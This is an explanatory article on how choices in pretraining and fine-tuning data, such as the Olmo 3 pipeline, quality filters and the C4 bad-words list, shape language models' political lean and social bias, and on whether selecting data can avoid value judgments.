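# Value judgments in training data, and how small fine-tuning sets shift a language model's bias

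## How does training data give a language model its opinions?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When someone asks one of them whether cities should cap rents or a country should admit more refugees, the reply may favour a side. Researchers use "opinions" as shorthand for what a model tends to write on contested questions, without implying that it holds beliefs.

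Those tendencies come from training, and therefore from curation, which means choosing, filtering, weighting or writing the text that the model learns from. Engineers do some of this work themselves and some through rules they write, but other language models do a good deal of it. Most research on the political effects of training concerns left-right politics in the United States, and its findings can be applied to other countries only with caution.

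### How prediction picks up a slant

What a model writes depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. At each word in a training passage, the training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next and changes the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The error at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, and the average error over a corpus is the cross-entropy. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, states the aim of training formally. He treats a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words and judges a language model by how close its own distribution comes to that one.

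Suppose that in some corpus the phrase "the minimum wage should be" continues with "raised" 70% of the time and "abolished" 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of 0.61. An even split has an error of 0.69, and a confident 0.9 for "raised" has an error of 0.76. Training therefore pulls the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whatever produced them. Models also generalise. Resnik stresses that their power comes from extracting patterns, which goes well beyond copying sentences, so a model can give a slanted answer to a question that its corpus never contained.

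The procedure does not distinguish facts from social habits. Resnik's example is the word "nurse". Statistically, a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Healthcare is part of the word's meaning, and the blue clothing is a harmless convention of the present day. But it would often be wrong to act on the association with dresses, for instance by assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the training text, all three associations are just words that occur near other words. Resnik concludes in a position paper that harmful bias is unavoidable in models of this design. Many researchers would dispute that conclusion, but his description of what the prediction stage rewards is standard.

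### From a web page to the base model

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Many companies don't disclose what their corpus contains, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to trace a single page through it, such as a blog post that argues about a city's housing policy.

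The post enters the training data through Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies as much of the web as it can reach from a starting list of sites. The blog's owner can publish instructions that tell crawlers to stay away. The Olmo team took 104 of Common Crawl's snapshots, up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Fixed rules then discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. The length rule alone removed 103.4 billion documents. About 38.7 billion remained, and removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. If a hundred sites had reprinted the housing post, the corpus would now hold one copy, so removing duplicates also lowers the weight of opinions that spread by being reprinted.

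Next, a classifier (a small program that sorts documents) assigned the post to one of 24 topics, among them "Politics". The team had trained it on labels from other language models. A quality filter, which is a rule or classifier that decides which documents are good enough for a training corpus, then scored the post. The score measured how closely the post resembled the team's positive examples, which came from collections of chatbot conversations and instructions and from a set of questions with plain-language explanations. The negative examples were a sample of ordinary web text. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40 per cent and repeated the best pages up to seven times. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that for the web text of the previous model, OLMo 2, the institute used a flat cut and kept only the top 10 per cent. People set both thresholds, and a housing post of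 middling quality would have been kept for the newer model but dropped for OLMo 2.

Earlier developers used a different standard to select web pages. According to *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of lecture slides by Held, a researcher who worked on pretraining data at Meta, OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to keep web pages that resembled GPT-2's corpus. Reddit users' preferences therefore helped determine the training data for both models.

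To decide how much text each topic should supply, the Olmo team trained many very small models on different mixtures, scored them on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and calculated which mixture would do best. That mixture had a much larger share of science and software text than the web does. When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or code alone, it got a different mixture each time. The same calculation set the share of political text, although none of the tests measured political balance. The final corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens is 76 per cent web pages, 14 per cent academic PDFs, and 0.04 per cent Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

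The model that pretraining produces, before any further training, is called the base model. The Olmo team also counts two shorter stages as part of its base model's training, the first on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on long documents. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as a web page might.

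### From an example answer to an assistant

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on preferences between answers. Each step is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, supplied 302,406 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3. These might include a user's question such as "Should my city cap rents?" The Olmo team decided which prompts to keep and thinned out topics that did not suit the model, such as requests for images and bare greetings. The team also replaced answers from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1, so any leaning GPT-4.1 has on rent control would enter the training set through its answer.

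Ettinger and colleagues say that one of their filters removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", and they name no other country's. Their appendix describes only a rule against answers whose text is at least 5 per cent Chinese characters, so it is unclear how they identified the values.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to predict the example answer from the question, using the same calculation as in pretraining. This training raises the probability of that wording and, through generalisation, of similar answers to similar questions.

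Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. The Olmo team marked answers in two main ways. For many prompts, it took one answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much smaller one in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, and marked the large model's answer as better without comparing the two. For others, it collected four answers from a pool of models, had GPT-4.1 score them, and paired the best with the worst. Human taste played a smaller part. The team limited the difference in length between paired answers in chat data because model graders tend to prefer long ones. It also capped WildChat at 35 per cent of the preference prompts, explaining in a footnote that anyone who had spent a month reading them would do the same.

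The method that turns these marks into new weights is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the Olmo version, training adjusts the weights to increase, on average over all pairs, the quantity

log σ( (β/|c|) · log[p(c)/p₀(c)] − (β/|r|) · log[p(r)/p₀(r)] )

Here c is the chosen answer and r the rejected one, and |c| and |r| are their lengths in tokens. The model in training gives an answer the probability p, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The quantity grows as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under the frozen copy. The formula uses the marks as they are, so if the better-marked answers on rent control mostly favor one side, the model moves toward that side, whether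 or not anyone intended it.

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass automatic checks or, in general chat, that a judge model scores highly. The Olmo staff then chose between candidate models partly by benchmark scores and partly by what they call a "vibe test", in which they tried the models and judged the replies themselves.

### Why a short run is enough

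The smaller Instruct model, which has 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 3.4 billion tokens of example answers, about one for every 1,700 tokens in pretraining. It started from a model that had already been fine-tuned on 45.4 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Together, the two stages come to less than 1 per cent of the pretraining text.

A small fine-tuning set can shift a model's opinions because the model's weights already encode grammar, facts and many points of view. The pretraining corpus contains editorials for and against rent control, and a base model can continue either. Fine-tuning only needs to change which view the model expresses by default. The examples in a fine-tuning set also tend to agree with one another, so the small changes they make to the weights add up, whereas opposing pages in the pretraining corpus push the weights in opposite directions.

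Results from the Olmo project are consistent with this. The team fine-tuned an OLMo 2 model on a basic set of 100,000 example answers, and on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples from WildChat. Adding the WildChat examples raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares chat answers, from 5.8 to 19.2. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 50.0 to 51.9. The model's manner changed much more than its knowledge, though AlpacaEval is known to reward style. Much smaller sets can work too. Held cites LIMA, a set of only 1,000 hand-picked examples that brought a model surprisingly close to the best of its time. None of these results measure political opinion, so evidence about it has to come from experiments that test it directly.

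*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For GPT-3, this reduces the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. With the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

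Fine-tuning on a handful of examples changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses that version. Few-shot prompting places the examples in the prompt instead, which leaves the weights unchanged and affects only that conversation.

### What "bias" and "value judgment" mean

People who argue about biased AI often mean different things by "biased". In statistics, a bias is a tendency, and the term implies no blame. Resnik defines bias in this neutral sense, so that a system is more biased the less its output depends on its input. He measures bias as the inverse of the divergence between the probabilities of the outputs given the input and their probabilities without it. A system that gives the same reply to everything has zero divergence and infinite bias. He adds that every useful system has some predisposition of this kind, and that learning would be impossible without one.

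Bias can also mean unfair treatment of a group, as when the party guest takes the woman for a nurse or a model marks down job applicants for their dialect. Calling a tendency unfair means applying a norm, and Resnik, following earlier work by Blodgett and colleagues, holds that no analysis of harmful bias can avoid doing so.

A political lean is a measured tendency of a model's answers towards one political side. Political lean and unfair treatment can occur separately. A model may favour higher taxes in every answer and still treat applicants of all parties alike, while another may score as perfectly centrist and still sort CVs by sex. Resnik's argument concerns social groups and does not show that any particular political lean is inevitable.

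A value judgment is a decision about what is good, important or acceptable that the facts alone do not settle. A classifier can be right or wrong about whether the housing post is in English, but deciding whether a model for the general public should learn only from English pages is a value judgment. A single step of a training recipe often involves both facts and value judgments. For example, tests can show that a given mixture of topics improves mathematics scores, but deciding to choose the mixture by those scores is a value judgment.

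### How researchers measure a lean

One way to measure a model's opinions is a fixed questionnaire. The researcher gives the model statements such as "the government should do more to reduce income differences", has it choose from a list of replies, and scores its choices as a survey organisation would score a voter's. The other method is to ask open questions, let the model answer in its own words, and have a grader label each answer as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The grader may be a person or another language model, called a model judge. A questionnaire is quick and easy to repeat, and free answers are closer to what users see, but both methods have faults that limit how far their results can be trusted.

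A model's lean score is the share of its labelled answers that lean right minus the share that lean left. It runs from −1 (every answer leans left) to +1 (every answer leans right). If a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 lean left, 30 are neutral and 10 lean right, its score is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.5. If the same model scores +0.1 after fine-tuning, it has shifted rightward by 0.6. Published studies differ on which side gets the minus sign, so writing "leftward" or "rightward" is safer than giving the sign alone. A score of zero is ambiguous because a model gets it whether all 100 answers are neutral or 50 lean each way.

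## Can training data be chosen without making a value judgment?

The Olmo team's cut-offs look like ordinary engineering settings, and a developer who wanted to stay out of ethics and politics might hope to fix all such settings on technical grounds. There is a general argument that nobody can. Applied to training data, it runs as follows:

1. A developer has to select some text and leave out the rest.
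2. Text is good training material only for some purpose, and facts alone do not settle what a model should be for.
3. Different selections produce models that affect people differently.
4. Choosing between options that affect people differently, for a purpose that the facts leave open, means deciding what is good, important or acceptable.
5. So selecting training text involves a value judgment.

Going from unequal effects to a value judgment only applies the definition of "value judgment", so a critic has to dispute the other premises. The premise that the effects are unequal is a factual claim, and a weak form of it is easy to support. For example, a model trained only on English pages will serve Swahili speakers worse than one trained on both languages. The premise doesn't specify how large the differences are, and for some selections of data they may be negligible.

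The argument that choosing training data involves a value judgment is about what it would take to justify the choice. A student who downloads a standard corpus may never think about values, but anyone who fully explained why a model should learn from some pages and not others would eventually have to say what matters, and to whom.

### A corpus is always somebody's language

Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, argues that curation is unavoidable and already happening, so developers can only decide how much thought to give it. She counts any choice about what goes into a dataset as curation, whether the developer selects by subject, style or speaker. Curation is unavoidable under this definition because even taking whatever is easiest to download counts. The substance of her argument is her account of what the developer ends up with.

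Linguists who want to know how a group of people talks and thinks collect a representative sample of its speech. A training corpus is also a sample of some people's speech, and it carries their habits and values even when nobody recorded who they were. Rogers denies that there is any "language in general" for a corpus to capture. Even a corpus of British English would misrepresent the country if it sampled only Londoners. To represent the whole country, the compilers of the British National Corpus had to sample carefully, document their speakers and negotiate at length with publishers. A developer who skips that work gets a mixture of unknown make-up, which should not be mistaken for a neutral standard. The mixture also affects people, who pick up words and associations from the language around them. By 2021 some of that language already came from machines. Rogers cites a report that GPT-3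 alone was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

To protect privacy, developers have to decide whose details a model should not learn, because the prediction task doesn't determine this. GPT-2 could reproduce personal contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. The same ability lets a model remember facts about presidents, which developers want.

Researchers have raised several objections to deliberate curation. Some would rather leave hateful text in the corpus so that the model learns to recognise it and can suppress it in its output. Rogers grants that this may work better than filtering, but anyone who tests the method must still decide what counts as hateful and build a test set to match. Others see curation as a step backwards, because the field advanced by replacing hand-written rules with learning from huge datasets, and programs mastered chess and Go without expert knowledge.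 She replies that those games are closed worlds with known rules, whereas language is shaped by society and also influences it. She also called the models of the day brittle. That point is weaker now that models have improved so much, but her argument that value judgments are unavoidable does not depend on it. She answers the complaint that no dataset can be perfect by saying that datasets can still be improved.

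Rogers fully accepts one objection, that curating data means designing a world, and neither linguistics nor social science has a ready answer to which world it should be. Even a single attribute can mean different things in different countries. Discrimination by skin tone concerns race in the United States, while in India skin tone stands in for ethnicity, caste and class. Rogers treats this as an objection to imposing one set of values on everybody, and asks developers to document their choices so that users know what they are getting. This answer is incomplete where a few general-purpose models serve most users, because documentation lets people know whose choices they are living with but doesn't give them an alternative.

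### How much evidence is enough?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the company makes the value judgment outside the technical work, when it decides what the model is for, and that the engineers then carry out the decision by neutral means. Philosophers of science had the same dispute about scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought it was not enough to point out that scientists choose which problems to study, since opponents could say that this choice comes before the scientific work. He argued that scientists also make value judgments within the scientific procedure, when they accept hypotheses.

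No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, a factory inspector should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The inspector would be right to treat the two cases differently even if the statistics were identical.

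Inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the idea to earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods and classify data. One of her cases is a cancer study of dioxins, a group of pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts applied a new classification, could not readily agree, and resorted to majority votes. Calling every borderline slide harmless will probably miss some cancers and may leave regulation too lax, while calling every one cancerous will raise false alarms and may make industry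 pay for needless rules. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

Douglas agrees with Hempel that values bear on how much support a hypothesis needs before we act on it, but not on whether a piece of evidence supports it.

### An abuse filter, with invented numbers

Filtering a corpus has the same structure. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that each post is abusive, and the developer chooses a threshold and removes every post above it. The corpus holds 10,000 abusive posts and 100,000 harmless posts in a dialect for which the filter is often wrong. These figures are invented.

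| Threshold | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts left in | Harmless dialect posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 | 20,000 (20%) |
| Lenient | 6,000 (60%) | 4,000 | 3,000 (3%) |

The strict threshold removes 3,000 more abusive posts than the lenient one, but also 17,000 more harmless ones. If leaving in one abusive post does k times as much harm as losing one harmless dialect post, and harms add up, then the total harm is 1,000k + 20,000 at the strict threshold and 4,000k + 3,000 at the lenient one. The two are equal when k is 17,000 / 3,000, or about 5.7. Anyone who puts k above 5.7 should choose the strict threshold, and anyone who puts it lower should choose the lenient one.

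The developer can measure everything in the table but can't measure k, which depends on how one weighs a model that turns abusive more readily against one that understands the dialect's speakers less well. The facts still matter a great deal. If the corpus held 50,000 abusive posts instead of 10,000, with the same error rates, the break-even point would fall to about 1.1, and many people who had disagreed would agree on the strict threshold.

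A better filter would also help. One that removed 95% of the abuse but only 1% of the harmless dialect posts would beat both options for any positive k. Douglas likewise says that only a more accurate laboratory test reduces both errors at once, and that accuracy costs money. When she wrote, a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Somebody has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price, and where to set the better filter's threshold.

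People first had to label examples of abuse to train the filter, and some posts were borderline, like some of the pathologists' slides. Resnik notes that language that is unacceptable in a public discussion may be acceptable among members of a marginalised group. A labeller who sees only the post cannot always tell which setting it came from, and has to lean towards calling it either abusive or acceptable.

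### Attempts to avoid the judgment

The simplest proposal is to avoid selecting data by using all of it. An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper suggested this, arguing that training sets are now so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Rogers replies that this universe is far smaller than all human speech and writing. People differ in their access to technology and in their power to defend their privacy and copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep huge volumes of text to themselves. A developer who tried to collect it all would be deciding that completeness outweighs privacy. Even a developer who used only the open web would have to decide whether to keep duplicates.

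Drawing pages at random prevents the developer from favouring individual pages, but it requires a list to draw from and a unit to draw. If the web consisted of 1,000 one-page personal blogs and one forum with 9,000 pages, a random sample of pages would be about 90% forum pages. If the developer instead drew sites at random and took one page from each, the forum would supply about one page in a thousand. Both methods are random, so the developer still has to decide whether pages, sites or perhaps authors should have an equal chance of being chosen.

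Giving people equal weight suggests that a corpus should mirror the population. This is right for some research, and Rogers agrees with the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that a model of how people use language should reflect their actual use. A social scientist who studies racism should not delete racist comments from the sample. For a product, it is hard to decide which population to mirror. Everyone alive, all English speakers, the citizens of one country and the product's own users would each give a different corpus. Someone must also decide which traits to match and whether people who write a lot should count for more. Even a corpus that matches the population may not be useful. Most questions people ask in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a question-answering system trained on the natural proportions would learn little of use, and it would also learn the public's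 mistakes about medicine.

That suggests selecting for accuracy alone, which is the right standard for a page about drug doses. But novels are not accurate, and a developer cannot look up whether cities should cap rents. A developer who drops all such text has decided that a model need not know fiction or argument. Two collections of true statements can also differ in emphasis, if one is about tenants who could stay in their homes and the other is about flats that landlords stopped letting. Where the facts are uncertain, the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

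Choosing data by benchmark scores still involves value judgments, because people choose the benchmarks, and the Olmo team got a different mixture of topics for each skill it optimised. Even the formula for a score can contain a judgment. Resnik passes on a reviewer's example, the F1 score, which gives equal importance to precision (here, the share of removed posts that were abusive) and recall (the share of abusive posts that the filter removed). If the dialect posts are the only harmless ones that the filter removes, its F1 is 0.46 at the strict threshold and 0.63 at the lenient one, so a developer who went by F1 would choose the lenient threshold. Someone who thinks an abusive post is ten times as harmful as a lost dialect post should choose the strict one. A developer who relies on F1 has accepted that the two errors count equally, perhaps without noticing.

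The remaining proposal is to leave the choice to users. It comes from Jeffrey's (1956) reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. According to Douglas, Jeffrey held that scientists need not weigh the consequences of wrongly accepting a theory. Ernan McMullin, who took the same side in the 1980s, assigned that task to the people who apply the theory. Scientists would then report only how probable a hypothesis is. For training data, a developer would delete nothing, publish every post with its probability of being abusive, and let each person who trains a model pick a threshold.

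Rudner anticipated this argument. He wrote, in effect, that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and must also decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends a strengthened version of it for scientists who advise policy makers.

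Douglas has a reply that fits training data better. Scientists take inductive risks long before they report a result, for instance when they classify slides or discard data, and people who see only the result cannot weigh those risks for themselves. Users of a finished model are in the same position, since they cannot put back the dialect posts that a filter removed before training, and few could afford to retrain the model. Some of the harm also falls on people who write in the dialect, whether or not they use the model. The proposal still has some merit, because a setting that users control moves a judgment to the people who live with the result and leaves the developer with fewer judgments to make. The developer must still decide, among other things, which settings to offer and what the default should be.

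### When the bias is in the language itself

Solving every sampling problem would still leave the one Resnik describes. On his account, a language model predicts text well because it captures much of what lies behind the text, including people's prejudices. The prediction task does not separate prejudice from knowledge, as his example of the nurse showed. He doubts that post-training can remove the harmful part. It replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller group of human raters, whom the developer has selected and instructed. The training procedure also penalises large departures from the earlier model (through β in the DPO formula), because changing the model too much would damage what it learned in pretraining. Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models with extra training against bias described African Americans in positive terms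 but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

Resnik admits that this is an argument and not a proof. He also found it surprisingly hard to find systematic studies of harm to actual people, as opposed to tests in which models make hypothetical decisions. More importantly for the choice of training data, he assumes that pretraining uses a huge and essentially unsystematic sample of human text, and he allows that selected material might produce less bias. The Olmo corpus was already filtered systematically, though mainly for quality and test scores. So his argument, if it is sound, applies to developers who do not select data with bias in mind. Selecting data to reduce harmful bias would still require a value judgment, because developers would need some standard for which biases are harmful.

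Poibeau argues in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* that debiasing is itself a point of view, because it corrects departures from a norm and no universal norm exists. For example, people in different countries or parties disagree about whether an association between gender and profession is prejudice. He adds, based on a study of school newspapers, that even "good quality" text favours the language of the educated and well-off. He may claim more than he needs, since a standard can be a value judgment and still have nearly everyone's support. People who disagree about a great deal can agree that a chatbot should not insult its users, and Poibeau himself separates biases that break legal and ethical limits, which he says developers should eliminate, from those that only reflect opinion.

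Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, suppose that a developer could train a model on all the language that people of every group have ever produced. The model would reflect how people use language, which they call descriptive accuracy. But if people had connected "she" with nurses and "he" with programmers, the model would too, so it would lack normative correctness, which means reflecting language as it ought to be. The developer would have to either leave the bias in and risk spreading it, or take it out, which makes the model less accurate and may hide information that people need, including evidence that the bias exists.

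Deery and Bailey imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs out anything morally objectionable. It would also blur the robber whom the police want to identify. How much accuracy matters depends on the use. A speech recogniser has to transcribe a sexist sentence exactly as spoken, whereas a chatbot should never offer the same sentence as its own advice on marriage. Image search falls in between. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. The change might weaken a stereotype but also make the real disparity harder to see. Deery and Bailey add that search results were probably not accurate to begin with, in which case the dilemma between accuracy and avoiding bias does not strictly arise there.

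Many of Deery and Bailey's examples come from word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a point in a space, with words used in similar contexts close together. A current chatbot can report that people associate nursing with women without assuming that a given nurse is a woman. Its makers may therefore avoid part of the dilemma, although the dialect findings are a reason to doubt how thoroughly chatbots avoid such assumptions. Deery and Bailey would rather correct the outputs of each application than the underlying model. But the same pretrained model may be used for transcription, translation and conversation, and somebody still has to decide for which uses accuracy comes first.

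### Some value judgment, a political one, or a particular slant?

Three claims of very different strength are easily confused: that some value judgment is unavoidable, that a political judgment is unavoidable, and that a particular slant is unavoidable. The argument from selection establishes the first for a model that people will use. The argument from inductive risk adds that the people doing the technical work also make such judgments, so whoever commissions the model cannot make them all.

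Whether a political judgment is unavoidable depends on what "political" means and on what the model is for. If every decision that favours some people over others is political, then political judgment is unavoidable, but choosing a typeface that some readers find difficult is also political. If "political" means dividing left from right, the choice of data need not be political, because people on either side could put k above or below 5.7. A developer who selects games to train a model that predicts chess moves may never face a question on which left and right differ. But users of a general-purpose chatbot will ask about rent control and abortion, so its developer must decide how much argument on such subjects to include in the corpus, and what to do with pages that one side calls hateful and the other calls frank. These are political judgments, or at least judgments with foreseeable political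 effects, even when the developer makes them by default. The finished model may or may not be able to give neutral answers despite them.

The argument does not show that any particular slant is unavoidable. A developer's choices might push a model left, right or, on a given measure, hardly at all, and it takes experiments to find out which. In *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, Humphreys (2025) concludes from maps and similar cases that organising information is always "a projection of a worldview", but the map example supports a weaker conclusion. As he points out, every flat map distorts the globe, and the familiar Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is in fact 14 times its size. Cartographers have to choose a projection, but they can avoid shrinking Africa by choosing an equal-area one, which keeps the true proportions and distorts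 shapes instead. A navigator and a geography teacher can each have good reasons for preferring a different map that don't depend on a worldview.

Anyone who defends a corpus by saying that it contains everything, or that benchmark scores determined its make-up, is denying that choosing the data required a value judgment. The replies above show why those defences fail. If nobody denied that some value judgment is unavoidable, a critic could fairly call the claim trivial, since choosing a pen involves a value judgment too. The judgment can also be specific. If a developer publishes the filter's error rates, the number of posts of each kind and the chosen threshold, outsiders can work out which values of k would justify the choice and object to them. A developer who never considers this judgment has still picked a threshold. Rudner thought that scientists who refuse to examine such decisions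 end up making them haphazardly and leave an essential part of their method uncontrolled.

The claim that every corpus involves values becomes trivial when people use it as a retort. It is no reason to accept or reject a particular corpus, because some value judgments have better reasons behind them than others. Similarly, Douglas insists that scientists who admit that values play a part in their work must still give good arguments for what they decide.

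## What do real data filters keep and throw away?

When a developer publishes a filter, or describes it well enough to copy, outsiders can run it on text whose authors they know something about and compare what it keeps with what it drops. Most studies that do this use English text, and many look at dialects and social groups in the United States.

### Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular links

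OpenAI described its quality filter for GPT-3 in 2020, and several later developers used similar ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from that description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. The filter is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each word or short phrase a weight and converts the total into a probability. The team set the weights using 240 million words of text that OpenAI had treated as good and 240 million words of random web text. The good text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and an open copy of GPT-2's corpus of pages popular on Reddit. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart with about 92% accuracy. A new page's quality score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the good text, so the score measures how closely the page resembles the three chosen collections.

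To find out whose writing scores well, the team needed texts of one kind by people from different places, so it collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. It used each school's postal code and county to look up census figures.

Subject matter affected scores the most. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held constant. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9.

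The school's surroundings mattered less. A newspaper's average score was about 1 point higher with a doubling of local home values, a quadrupling of the number of pupils, a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of the county's people living in urban areas, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a degree. But these advantages often occur together. One school might have 2,000 pupils in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 pupils in a wholly rural county where those figures are 15% and $100,000. The study's coefficients imply that the first school's newspaper would score about 14 points higher. Still, all the measured factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural papers outscore urban ones. Papers in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score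 higher, but the main regression leaves out voting, so this may only reflect other differences between those counties.

A defender of the filter could reply that richer schools simply produce better journalism. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the scores with three other standards of good writing:

- **Accuracy.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference.
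- **Examiners' marks.** In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the mark was only weakly correlated with the filter's score (0.12). The exam question made far more difference. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than essays on the question used for comparison.
- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

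Each of these standards has its own biases, but a filter that measured good writing in general should agree closely with at least one of them. The study is limited to schools that used one website template, and its filter is only a reconstruction. OpenAI also used the scores to set each page's chance of selection, so a low-scoring page could still get in.

### Home inspectors, sopranos and online shops

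Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked beyond school newspapers to the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where site owners describe themselves, and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location where possible. They then took one other page from each site and ran six quality filters and four language detectors on it.

For most of the filters, the team calculated what share of each group's pages would be removed if a developer dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, and what share would remain if the developer kept only the highest-scoring tenth. If scores were unrelated to the author, both shares would be 10% for every group. With the GPT-3 filter, dropping the lowest tenth removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. Keeping only the highest tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages and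 37% of game developers' pages. With a filter that used only Wikipedia as its example of good text, keeping the highest tenth retained a third of sopranos' pages, and dropping the lowest tenth removed about a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves "momma" or "mama".

Pages score differently mainly because of their topic. Filters built on pages that Reddit users or Wikipedia editors had linked to gave high scores to news and media sites, while the filter built on Wikipedia itself favoured science and entertainment, which Wikipedia covers well. A home inspector's advice about damp may be clear and correct but still score low because it is unlike most of the text the filters were built on. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all five of the quality filters that use a trained model.

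The sixth quality filter uses no reference text. Its rules, taken from the language model Gopher, check features such as length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common English words. They removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites but only 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages were product lists, and their original content may have been mostly pictures. Even a rule about repetition therefore affects how much text about fashion a model is trained on.

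The filters all favoured individuals over organisations. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and budgets. A country's scores also did not rise with its economic output.

Location mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, but detectors also mistook the names of products, people and places for foreign text. A developer who wants only English may therefore unintentionally lose English written in Asia. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, whereas real pipelines apply several in sequence. They also note that exclusion is not always a loss to the author, since some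 people would rather keep their writing out of training data.

### A list of forbidden words

Google's 2019 C4 corpus used a much cruder filter, which dropped every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words. Other people had compiled the list to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter had removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion), presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

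The makers wanted to remove offensive language. When the auditors sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. The auditors read a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. These documents were about things like marriage and dating, but most of the sample was roughly what the makers had meant to exclude.

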